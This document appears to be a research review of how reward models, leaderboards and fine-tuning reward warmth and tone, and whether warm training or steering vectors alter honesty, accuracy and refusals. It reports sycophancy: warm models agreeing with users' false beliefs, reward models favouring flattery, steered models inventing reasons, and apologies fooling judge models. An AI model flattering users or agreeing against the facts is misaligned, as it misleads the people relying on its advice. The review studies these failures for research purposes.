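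Warmth can earn a reward even if no rater cares about it. A kind tone is easy to detect and honest advice can be hard to recognise, so suppose the reward model detects only tone. The raters who ignore tone still preferred the warm reply in 68 of the 100 pairs, because it usually gave the better advice. The reward model trained on their choices therefore gives 0.75 points for warmth and nothing for disclosure. If it is trained on the choices of the raters who like warmth, it gives 1.39 points for warmth. Real reward models are neural networks that detect many more than two features, and they probably fall somewhere between these extremes.

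### Tone on a public leaderboard

The best-known evidence on how people vote comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors send a prompt to two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better reply. Arena, which runs the site, fits the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes to give each chatbot a score, then ranks the chatbots by score.

*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024) added terms for length and formatting to the formula. The length term is the difference between the two replies' lengths divided by their sum. It is 0.02 for replies of 500 and 520 tokens (words or parts of words) and 0.33 for replies of 20 and 40 tokens. If people vote for a chatbot only because its replies are long, the length term should account for that advantage and the chatbot's own score should fall.

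Arena extended the method in 2025 to emoji and tone. With the simplest coding of tone, the regression is

P(left reply wins) = σ(β_left − β_right + Σ γ_j z_j + Σ δ_k (t_k,left − t_k,right))

Here β is a chatbot's score, each z is a difference in length, formatting or emoji, and t_k is 1 if a reply belongs to tone class k and 0 if it doesn't. The weights γ and δ measure how much each style feature and each tone class affects the vote.

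A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sorted the chatbots' replies into five classes: very positive (extremely enthusiastic or cheerful), positive (friendly, supportive), neutral (calm, factual), negative (slightly dismissive or mildly critical) and very negative (angry, sarcastic or clearly critical). It was instructed to ignore the user's messages and how positive or negative the subject itself was. The classes still mix tone with stance, because criticism counts as negative. A calm reply telling the seller that he would be wronging the buyer could be classed as negative because of its advice.

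Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time and negative ones 78 per cent of the time. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a 64 per cent win rate corresponds to a lead of 0.58 points. Once the regression adjusted for style and tone, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose, though all three models are now old.

People did not always prefer the nicer reply. Very negative replies beat neutral ones 54 per cent of the time and beat mildly negative ones 65 per cent of the time. Arena suggests that this comes from users who asked for abuse, with prompts such as "Roast me", and voted for the chatbot that gave it.

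The analysis is observational, as Arena acknowledges, so cheerful replies may also have been better replies. Including a score for each chatbot adjusts for overall differences in quality between chatbots, but not for differences between replies from the same chatbot. A chatbot may well be cheerful when it can do what the user wants and flat when it has to refuse, in which case some of the apparent reward for cheerfulness is a reward for complying. Arena also reports that positive tone kept its strong effect when the regression left out formatting. This is weak reassurance, because the effect of formatting may then appear as an effect of tone. Using the method to score value training raises a further problem if the training itself changed the tone.

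Arena said it would soon add the tone control to every leaderboard category. It is unclear whether the current leaderboard applies it, so anyone quoting a ranking should check which controls were on.

### Flattery in matched pairs

An experimenter can avoid the observational problem by changing only a reply's tone. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite replies to exaggerate one feature at a time. Because rewriting tends to change other things too, such as grammar or word choice, they used a method from *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), in which the language model also rewrites the exaggerated reply back into a plain one. They then compared the two rewritten texts, so any side effects of rewriting should appear in both and roughly cancel.

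The five features were length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. Only sycophancy concerns emotional tone, and it mixes tone with stance. Bharadwaj and colleagues define it as excessive agreement with the user, but their example is also effusive. It turns a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise into "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" and continues in the same tone. A preference for such a reply could be a preference for agreement, warmth or both.

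They tested sycophancy on 100 questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy. Three people judged each pair of replies. *Skew* is the share of pairs in which a model prefers the exaggerated reply. *Miscalibration* is the share in which it disagrees with most of the human judges. The reward models' miscalibration averaged 39.4 per cent across all five features.

People chose the sycophantic reply about half the time, while three judge models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it in roughly 75 to 85 per cent of cases. By contrast, newer judges penalised emotional answers in mathematics and science. The difference may arise because flattery seems more fitting when people ask for agreement about modern art.

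People were split about evenly, and the four reward models chose the sycophantic reply slightly less often than people did. The models disagreed with the human majority on 40.6 per cent of the pairs, compared with about 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. A reward model can therefore choose flattering replies about as often as people do and still be poor at predicting which ones people like.

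Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in the data used to train all four reward models. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one reply used a list, annotators chose it 65.5 per cent of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4 per cent, which corresponds to a score difference of only 0.18 points in the Bradley-Terry formula. Yet on the rewritten pairs, the reward models disagreed with people about jargon more than half the time. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. This suggests that training can turn a slight imbalance in the data into a strong preference. However, the clearest imbalances were for lists and jargon, so the evidence that a preference for flattery arose the same way is weaker.

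Bharadwaj and colleagues' remedy is *counterfactual augmentation*. They took ordinary preference pairs in which neither reply had the unwanted feature, added the feature to the rejected reply, and trained the reward model further on the result. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and accuracy on a general benchmark hardly changed. Miscalibration fell for vagueness, jargon and, to a lesser extent, length, but rose for sycophancy, from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent. They attribute this rise to overcorrection, because the reward models already chose sycophantic replies less often than people did.

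It is easy to overcorrect by adding pairs in which a warm reply loses to a curt one. In the invented data, the raters who ignored tone preferred the warm reply in 68 pairs and the curt one in 32. If the reward model picks up only tone, adding 36 pairs won by the curt reply would bring the reward for warmth to zero. Adding 100 would lower it to −0.66, and the chatbot would learn to be curt. Balancing the data so that the preferred reply is warm as often as the rejected one should avoid this.

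### How far wording sways people on moral questions

These votes and rewrites all concern general questions. The first evidence that people might prefer a chatbot's answers to moral questions came from *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024). In a Turing test, a judge tries to tell a computer's replies from a person's. In this modified version, 286 American adults first compared ten pairs of short passages without being told that a computer had written any of them. Each passage explained why some act, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or wasn't wrong. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair, and the other was the best available from a class of 68 philosophy undergraduates.

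For each quality, participants could choose either passage or express no preference. In every ten comparisons, they chose GPT-4's passage as more intelligent about three more times than the student's, on average. The difference was 1.5 times for trustworthiness and 1.2 for virtue. Only seven people guessed that a human might not have written all the passages. Once told, most could identify GPT-4's.

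Warmth probably doesn't explain the preference, because participants didn't find GPT-4's passages significantly more compassionate or more emotional. After learning that a computer had written half the passages, they tended to describe those as more rational and less emotional. Polish is a more likely explanation. GPT-4's passages were 25 per cent longer on average, and 70 per cent of participants later mentioned word choice as a difference, and the same share mentioned length. Where the student wrote that the robber "hurt an innocent man", GPT-4 wrote of the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy". Both condemn the robbery, so the verdict can't explain a preference between them. Participants could prefer one for its phrasing or because they think rights are a better reason, and Aharoni and colleagues concede that style and content are hard to separate.

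In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) tested the effect of wording directly, though with two GPT-3.5 models that were already very old. On dilemmas like pushing someone off a footbridge, participants agreed with the models' answers more often than with people's. This preference disappeared when the researchers had the older model's answers rewritten to be shorter and contain typos, which they take as a sign that linguistic quality affects how acceptable a moral judgment seems.

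Their other results make this doubtful. For the older model alone, the preference wasn't statistically significant to begin with. Length and typing errors influenced whether participants thought a person had written an answer, but didn't predict whether they agreed with it. Content seemed to matter more. Words such as "lives" and "save", which often signal cost-benefit reasoning, were associated with disagreement, and "murder" was associated with agreement.

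Neither study varied warmth, so neither shows that people mistake warmth for good moral judgment. Passages about why robbery is wrong also give a writer little reason to be warm. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, published in January 2025, reports four experiments with 556 evaluators in total. The evaluators rated AI-written responses as more compassionate than those of human experts and also preferred them. This doesn't establish that they preferred the responses because of the compassion, but a reward model trained on such choices could learn to score compassionate responses higher.

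### Taking a bias out of a reward model

In 2026 researchers tried several ways to remove such biases from a trained reward model. Some methods, such as counterfactual augmentation, add training data. Others edit the model's internals, which takes fewer resources.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, look for a direction in the activations that represents the unwanted cue. They average the activations for texts with the cue, subtract the average for matching texts without it, and scale the result to length 1 to get p. Before the reward model scores an answer with activations h, they replace h with h − (p·h)p, which has no component along p. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, instead edit the weights w that turn the activations into a score. Because the score is w·h plus a constant, removing p completely from w gives the same scores as removing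 it from h. The methods differ in how they find the direction and how much of it they remove. Liu and colleagues also choose which cues to correct for each new dataset.

A finer-grained approach is to find the individual units whose activity follows a cue and hold them at a typical value. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) applied this to five cues, the closest to tone being exclamation marks. One of the reward models tested, FsfairX, was right 91 per cent of the time when the better answer had more exclamation marks than the worse one, and 71 per cent when it had fewer. Holding the units fixed barely narrowed this gap. An existing correction for length alone did more, raising the lower figure to 78 per cent, perhaps because excitable answers also tend to be long.

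Those methods need someone to name the cue in advance. In *REWARDEXPLAINER*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to propose features that a reward model favours, then checked each proposal by adding the feature to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. One reward model favoured "friendly, validating, or engaged conversational framing". This is the most direct evidence here that a reward model can favour warmth. The six features they presented as likely ways to inflate a score did not include friendliness, but did include repeating the user's situation or feelings to seem empathetic. They added such features to rejected answers and trained on the results.

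| Study | What it alters | Cue closest to tone | Result for that cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Training data | Sycophancy | Disagreement with people rose from 40.6 to 44.4% |
| Shinoda and colleagues | Individual units | Exclamation marks | Accuracy when the better answer had fewer: 71.1 to 72.2% in one reward model, unchanged in another |
| Fein and colleagues | Activations | Agreement with the user | No reduction in mistaken agreement without a loss elsewhere, such as less justified agreement |
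| Liu and colleagues | Final weights | Sycophancy | Sycophancy score of two trained chatbots was 0.04 instead of 0.08, and 0.03 instead of 0.11 |
| He and colleagues | Training data | Sycophancy | Accuracy rose by 1 and 4 points in two reward models and fell by 2 in a third |

The apparently contradictory results for sycophancy come from different tests. Fein and colleagues used factual questions that the reward model could answer correctly by itself, and had the user suggest a wrong answer. The five reward models then favoured the user's error in 24 to 63 per cent of cases. Removing a single direction didn't solve this, probably because the activations don't separate agreeing with a user who is wrong from agreeing with one who is right, which is desirable. Liu and colleagues used another language model to judge how sycophantic the trained chatbots' answers were. A chatbot could do well on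 that test by flattering less, without becoming more willing to contradict people. If the activations also don't separate warmth from good moral advice, removing a "warmth direction" could remove some of the preference for good advice too.

Overall gains also need careful interpretation. On a benchmark of tricks for inflating rewards, He and colleagues raised one reward model's accuracy from 70.2 to 78.7 per cent, but the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2. He and colleagues and Liu and colleagues also report gains on JudgeBiasBench, but their main results give only an average over all its biases. The benchmark's test of emotional wording also can't detect a bias against such wording.

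None of the main evaluations varies the warmth of moral advice. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested reward models on moral material but did not vary tone. In 88 to 95 per cent of pairs, five strong reward models preferred the story in which someone follows a social norm to the one in which they break it. But each story included the consequences of the act, and good conduct in stories often ends happily, so a reward model that favoured pleasant endings might also have scored well. In another test, on everyday right and wrong, one reward model's accuracy rose from 39 to nearly 100 per cent when the prompt included an instruction. An evaluator who finds that a debiased reward model does worse on moral questions should therefore try another prompt before blaming the debiasing.

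*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) studies a case closer to value training. It fits a reward model to preferences that the language model Gemma produced while following Anthropic's written principles for Claude, with a separate weight for each listed behaviour. The principles discourage sycophancy, yet the fitted weight for sycophancy was positive. The paper proposes restricting the signs of the weights so that good behaviours cannot lower the score and bad ones cannot raise it.

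That works only for behaviours that are clearly good or bad, and warmth is neither. Fixing its weight at zero as a compromise shifts the raters' preference for warmth onto other features that correlate with it. For the invented raters who liked warmth, removing *b* raises the reward for disclosure from 1.30 to 1.66, because the replies recommending disclosure were mostly warm and the raters' liking for warmth is now counted as a preference for disclosure. If the replies permitting concealment had usually been the warm ones, the reward for disclosure would have been too small.

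### Why warmth might deserve some reward

A reasonable objection to separating tone from moral judgment is that people who vote for the warmer of two replies may be choosing warmth deliberately and for good reason. A worried seller might be more likely to follow advice that doesn't make him feel like a criminal, and kind treatment has value in itself. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) concludes that warmth is neither uniformly beneficial nor harmful, and recommends adapting tone to the user's needs while preserving correctness, honesty and safety. Similarly, the users who asked Chatbot Arena's chatbots to insult them wanted a tone that suited their request.

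The objection is a sound argument against removing warmth from reward models altogether, but it doesn't show that a single score can measure values. Li and colleagues estimate the effect of style separately so that people can see both style and substance, without treating a preference for style as a mistake. A developer could do the same with warmth and moral verdicts.

Even separate estimates can hide how the value of warmth depends on the advice. A rater may like warmth towards a seller when the reply tells him to disclose a fault, and dislike it when the reply congratulates him on hiding one. The simple reward model adds 0.90 points for warmth in both cases, but the invented choices establish only that the two bonuses add up to 1.79. The same choices could result if warmth were worth 1.79 points in honest advice and nothing in dishonest advice, or the reverse. To estimate each bonus, the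 raters would have to compare warm and curt versions of the same advice.

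## What warmth training changes besides warmth

Rewarding warmth would do little harm if it made a model warmer without changing its advice. To test this, researchers have trained models to be warm and then asked them questions with known answers. Most of the questions are factual, so any conclusion about moral advice is an inference from those results.

### Five models trained to sound like a friend

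People often soften hard truths or tell white lies to protect a relationship. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) reasoned that warm language and going along with the other person must therefore often appear together in the human writing that models learn from. If so, training a model to be warmer should also make it less likely to contradict people.

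The researchers began with 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had made public, drawn equally from six types, including factual questions, requests for advice and requests that ChatGPT refused. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's 3,667 replies to be warmer, instructing it to preserve their exact meaning and facts, and compared 50 of the rewrites with the originals. They then fine-tuned five models from 2024 (Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o) on the rewritten conversations.

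To track warmth during training, the researchers used an automatic measure based on how much more likely a text is after words like "My friend said" than after words like "The stranger said". Warmth rose sharply over the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so they tested the models trained for two passes. Human raters agreed that the trained models' answers were warmer.

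The test questions covered trivia, popular misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4 and 35 per cent wrong, depending on the test. The warm models' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points in medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 in trivia. The table shows the average increase for the plain questions and for versions in which the user added something.

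| What the user added | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.24 |
| Any emotion | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief about the answer | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than most of these averages, so 7.43 is the safer figure to quote.

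Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a user who feels low and thinks the Earth is flat. The warm model sympathises and agrees, while the original politely corrects the mistake. Warm models made 11 points more errors than the originals when the user stated a false belief. But they already made about 7 points more when the user stated no belief, so only about 4 points come from extra agreement with the user.

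GPT-4o scored the answers, and a judge model could mark a warm answer down for its tone. That is less likely here than in the studies of judge bias, because the questions have known answers and the researchers checked a sample of the scores against human scores.

None of the four tests concerns right and wrong, but Ibrahim and colleagues mention early evidence that warm models also wrongly side with users who ask for personal advice. That is much closer to the car seller's case, since he might add that he feels awful and thinks buyers ought to check for themselves.

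### Ruling out other causes

Fine-tuning of any kind can damage a model, so the extra errors might have nothing to do with warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations.

The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. A general loss of ability or caution therefore doesn't explain the errors, at least in the larger models.

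Warm answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877. Shorter answers contained more errors, but the difference was only 0.32 points per 100 characters, and the error rate of warm answers was still 6.99 points higher after adjusting for length.

Warmth can lower accuracy even without retraining. When the researchers told three of the original models to be warm, accuracy often fell, though the drops were smaller and less consistent than after training. The largest, 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b, came when the user stated a false belief.

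For comparison, Ibrahim and colleagues also trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o to be cold, using the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models. Cold models consistently made fewer errors than warm ones, and the difference was statistically significant in 79 per cent of conditions. If the conversations or the training procedure had caused the warm models' extra errors, the cold models should have shown the same increase.

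An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), includes the rewriting instructions and reports that GPT-4o made the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. This strengthens the comparison, because any facts GPT-4o dropped or garbled while adding warmth would mostly be missing or wrong in the cold replies too.

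The cold models still can't show how much of the damage is due to warmth. Suppose that training on these conversations in any style adds *f* points of error, a warm style adds *w* and a cold style adds *c*. Then

change in the warm model = *f* + *w*

change in the cold model = *f* + *c*

Subtracting the cold model's change in errors from the warm model's gives *w* − *c*, not *w*. If the cold model's errors stay the same, *f* and *c* could both be zero, or *f* could be 5 and *c* −5. If the warm model makes 7 more errors, warmth is responsible for all 7 in the first case but only 2 in the second. A cold style may well reduce errors, since Llama-70b improved slightly after cold training. Measuring *f* separately would require training a model on the conversations with their original replies.

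The two styles may also differ in more than tone. GPT-4o's instructions were to validate the user's feelings in warm replies and remove such validation from cold ones. A model could easily learn from these replies to validate opinions too. When asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000, the warm Mistral-Small apologised for an earlier mix-up and told the user "You're absolutely right", which expresses agreement as well as friendliness. It then named John Swinney, but the correct answer is Alex Salmond.

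Cold training made GPT-4o unstable, so the researchers lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment during training. GPT-4o's results should be read with extra caution, since the cold version may have kept its accuracy partly because training changed it less. The two smallest models had no cold version, and one of them, Llama-8b, was the only model whose general knowledge declined.

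### Training on the replies as they were

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (October 2026) provided the missing comparison. It used three models of about 8 billion parameters and 15,870 conversations from the same public collection. One version of each model was trained on ChatGPT's original replies and the other on warm rewrites of them. Averaged over the three models, accuracy changed as follows on three of the tests that Ibrahim and colleagues had used.

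| Test | Trained on original replies (points) | Trained on warm rewrites (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | −7.0 | −6.7 |
| Popular misconceptions | −7.0 | −5.7 |
| Medicine | −5.0 | −5.3 |

The models lost about as much accuracy whether or not the replies were warm. In the equations, *f* was large and *w* was close to zero. The researchers attribute the loss to the mismatch between long, chatty conversations and short test questions. When they trained the models on 4,803 examples chosen to resemble the tests, warm answers reduced accuracy much less.

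This is a serious objection to attributing all 7.43 points to warmth, but it doesn't show that warmth does no harm. These models were small, and any fine-tuning seems to harm small models most. They also processed about five times as many conversations during training as Ibrahim and colleagues' models, at twice the learning rate used for most of those models. Both differences could have increased the general damage enough to hide a smaller effect of warmth. The cold versions of Qwen-32b and Llama-70b showed little sign of such damage. The new versions of the misconception and medicine tests were also multiple choice, which gives a warm model less opportunity to soften its answer than a free-form reply does.

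The finding about false beliefs still largely holds. The researchers measured agreement with users by asking the models about philosophy, politics and research after a user had stated an opinion. The original models already sided with the user at least 93 per cent of the time, so warmth training could not raise that rate by much.

They also added sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences to factual questions. This did not consistently hurt the warm models more than the originals. However, the main results average the four emotions, and in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, only sadness significantly widened the gap.

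Both effects probably exist, in proportions that depend on the model and the training. A developer who wants to know what warmth did to a particular model needs to compare all three versions, trained on warm, cold and unaltered replies.

### Whether warmth weakens refusals

Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, conclude instead that warmth training makes models easier to talk into harmful answers. They propose rewriting the users' messages in the training data to be blunt and sceptical, while keeping the assistant's replies warm and calming, so that the model sees warmth without submission.

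They gave each model 300 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage that it did not refuse.

| Model | Before training | Warm replies | Blunt users, original replies | Blunt users, warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 38.0 | 51.7 | 18.0 | 42.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.7 | 56.3 | 22.3 | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3 | 49.0 | 35.7 | 41.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.7 | 36.0 | 32.3 | 26.7 |

Ordinary warmth training made two models less safe and two safer, so the results don't support a general claim that it weakens safety. The experiment also had no model trained on the unaltered conversations, so warmth may not have caused these changes.

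The last two columns give a cleaner comparison, because both versions were trained on the same kind of blunt user messages. With warm, calming replies added, the share of requests not refused rose by 24 points in SmolLM3 and by 5 or 6 in Llama and Qwen, but fell by 6 in Mistral. With 300 requests, differences of 5 or 6 points could easily be chance. SmolLM3, a small model, is therefore the only one in which warmth seems to have weakened refusals.

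Tone may also have distorted the measurement. Cheung and Yang counted a request as refused if the reply contained one of about 30 phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Rewriting replies in a warmer style changes these phrases, so a model might refuse in new words and be counted as complying, or apologise, comply and be counted as refusing. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant exposed the same weakness in judge models by putting an apology in front of a harmful answer. Cheung and Yang's example of a warm refusal is a reply to a request for torture methods. The model says it isn't sure what the user means and offers to help once they explain, which is safer than giving instructions for torture but is hardly a moral objection.

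Several other differences could explain the disagreement with Ibrahim and colleagues, who used GPT-4o to identify refusals and compared a sample of its decisions with human ones. Cheung and Yang worked only with small models, trained them for up to five passes instead of two, and used a learning rate 20 times higher. Heavier training could change how often a model refuses, whatever the style of its replies. Llama-3.1-8B refused almost nothing before training, so its refusal rate could not fall much. These explanations remain guesses until someone tests each difference separately.

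The evidence that refusals stayed unchanged is also somewhat ambiguous. In the conspiracy-theory test, Ibrahim and colleagues counted a refusal as a correct answer, and the warm models' error rate was 5.4 percentage points higher. Some of that increase could come from the warm models being more willing to go along with misinformation, which the other test might miss because it used openly harmful requests.

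Cheung and Yang suggest that warmth and compliance with harmful requests become linked inside the model because they occur together in training data. To test this, they estimated one direction in the activations for warmth and another for compliance, then measured how closely the two aligned, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If their explanation is right, ordinary warmth training should bring the directions closer together, but the value fell in all four models, most sharply in Llama, from 0.846 to 0.029. They describe the analysis as exploratory, and it gives their explanation little support.

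### Empathy scores that stayed the same

When OpenAI began retiring GPT-4o in early 2026, thousands of users protested that the newer models felt cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) compared GPT-4o with two later OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. Each model went through five runs of 14 scripted conversations on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and self-harm. A judge model scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on six qualities.

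| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |
| Overall score | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 |

Empathy did not differ significantly between the models. The later models were better at noticing that someone was in danger, but they were also more likely to give advice that, under the scoring guide, only professionals should give. Keeman and Keeman were most concerned by a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm. GPT-4o's average score for crisis detection dropped to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

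The empathy result is weak evidence that the users were wrong. Every model had a median score of 9 out of 10, which left little room to detect a difference. All three models were also instructed to "be warm", which may have removed some of the difference users had noticed. The scoring tool belongs to Keido Labs, a company founded by the first author, and nobody had yet validated it against human experts. Judge models can give higher scores to an apologetic manner, so the safety scores could also partly reflect tone.

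The two changes in safety would barely have shown in the overall score, on which the models did not differ significantly. That score weights crisis detection at 30 per cent and advice safety at 20 per cent. If the two weights were swapped, GPT-5-mini's lead over GPT-4o would shrink from 0.13 points to almost nothing. Whether the later models are better therefore depends on how someone weighs a missed crisis against an overconfident answer, a moral judgment that is implicit in the score's weights.

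The three models differ in many ways besides their manner, so this comparison can't show what caused the changes. It does show how a model's behavior could change while its measured empathy stays the same.

### One warm instruction, opposite effects on honesty

Honesty is the closest thing to a moral value in these experiments. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* tested whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, for example when a user demands an article proving that the moon landing was a hoax. It gave two models the warm instruction that Ibrahim and colleagues had used. Compared with a plain instruction to be direct and accurate, the warm instruction raised GPT-4o-mini's honesty score from 12 to 44 per cent and lowered Llama-3.1-8B's from 50 to 38.

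Training gave mixed results too. After training on the public conversations, all three models were more honest when the replies had been made warm than when they had been left unchanged. But in the experiment with examples chosen to resemble the tests, models trained only on warm answers scored 7 to 29 points lower on honesty than models trained on answers whose tone suited the subject. The test has only 125 questions, so the smallest of these differences may be due to chance. The larger ones probably reflect more than tone, because the suited answers included firm replies to mistaken users, which could teach a model to correct people as well as to sound firm.

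Tone and substance can therefore change together, separately or in opposite directions. A developer can't assume that making a model warmer leaves its moral judgments unchanged, or treat greater warmth as evidence of better values. After training a model to be kinder to the car seller, the developer has to check whether it still tells him to disclose the fault.

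## Why steering a value can shift positivity instead

Training a model to be warm can change its advice as a side effect. Conversely, when a developer steers a model to change its advice, the steering can mostly make the model more positive instead.

### What goes into a steering vector

The simplest way to build a steering vector is to take a *difference of means*. A developer who wants a more honest model collects honest texts (set A) and dishonest ones (set B), records the activations h at one layer of the model for each text, and subtracts one average from the other:

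v = (mean of h over A) − (mean of h over B)

When the model answers a new question, the developer adds αv to its activations h. A positive α should push the answer towards set A, and a negative α towards set B.

The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets have in common and keeps every other average difference, wanted or not. Suppose that honesty adds a vector m to the activations and cheerfulness adds a vector c. If 80 per cent of the honest texts are cheerful but only 20 per cent of the dishonest ones are, then

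v = m + (0.8 − 0.2)c = m + 0.6c

Tone may also change the activations more than honesty does. If c is three times as long as m, the vector contains 1.8 units of cheerfulness for every unit of honesty. It would then mostly make the model cheerful, even though the developer would call it an honesty vector.

Choosing texts so that both sets are equally cheerful reduces v to m, but adding m still changes cheerfulness unless m and c are at right angles. The overlap between two directions is usually measured by their *cosine*, which is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones. If the cosine between m and c is 0.5, adding m also moves the activations towards cheerfulness by half the length of m. Balancing the texts doesn't remove this overlap, because it is a property of the model.

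### An axis for "good", "true" and "yes"

In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) found a large overlap of this kind in Qwen2.5-14B, an older open model. They asked the model whether it supported or opposed 175 value statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and recorded its activations just before it answered.

They used the *first principal component*, the direction along which the activations vary most, instead of subtracting means. They extracted it from 134 of the statements, on which the model was about evenly split between support and opposition. With such a split, the two methods should give similar directions if the model's answer is the main thing that varies. The answer does seem to be the main thing that varied, because positions along this axis correlated 0.89 with the model's choices, and no other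 component correlated above 0.3.

Lu and colleagues then derived two more axes from unrelated tasks. The word-valence axis came from a task in which the model labelled words such as "gain" and "loss" as positive or negative. The truth axis came from a task in which it checked claims about the alphabet, such as that *a* comes before *b*. The words' scores on the value axis and the word-valence axis had a correlation of 0.964. The alphabet claims' scores on the value axis and the truth axis had a correlation of 0.995. Lu and colleagues named the common direction the *valence-assent axis*.

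The two correlations only compare how the axes score the same items, so axes that point in different directions can look almost identical. If the activations form two tight groups, one for each answer, any axis running roughly from one group to the other will give the items nearly the same scores. In a direct comparison of the axes, the value axis had a similarity of 0.556 with the valence axis and 0.640 with the truth axis. If these are cosines, the angles are about 56 and 50 degrees. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity near zero, so the axes overlap substantially but are far from identical.

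Steering showed that the overlap affects the model's answers. The model rated news headlines as more positive when Lu and colleagues added the value axis and more negative when they subtracted it. The average rating moved across most of the scale. The model answered with different letters in the two tasks, so the effect wasn't just a preference for one letter. Steering also influenced which word the model chose from pairs like "correct" and "incorrect", but had no significant effect on pairs like "apple" and "banana".

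Steering also changed the reasons the model gave. Lu and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning before answering, and steered it throughout. When asked whether toads are frogs, it wrote about their shared classification if steered towards "yes" and about their differences if steered towards "no". When only one answer was correct, it sometimes made up facts to support the wrong one, for example that *i* comes before *h*, so "ice" comes before "house". In other runs it reasoned correctly that "house" comes first and then gave the wrong answer.

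In another test, the model evaluated 30 contested statements, and steering changed both its conclusions and its arguments for them. At the strongest settings, a judge model rated the reasoning sound in 67 per cent of cases when steering towards opposition, but in only 37 per cent when steering towards support. This may be because eight of the statements were claims such as that the Earth is flat, and supporting them requires bad evidence.

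This makes a steered model's stated reasons poor evidence of its values. If steering makes a model advise the car seller to disclose, the model may add that the buyer is relying on him. It may give this reason because it fits the advice, even though the model gives the buyer's trust no more weight than it did before steering.

### What the axis implies for a value vector

An honesty vector built from honest and dishonest answers will probably include some of this axis, because the model is likely to treat the honest answers as better. Adding the vector could make the model more likely to agree with the user. Agreeing is the honest answer if the seller asks "Should I tell the buyer?" but the dishonest one if he asks "Can I keep quiet about it?" On a test that contained only questions like the first, the model would appear to have become more honest. Lu and colleagues did not test moral advice,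 so this is an inference from their results.

The axis appeared in all eight models tested, though its overlap with valence and truth varied. The last two columns of the table show how well the axis predicted each model's own answers about the alphabet and how well it predicted the correct answers, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Similarity to valence axis | Similarity to truth axis | Predicts model's answer | Predicts correct answer |
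|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.68 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.56 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

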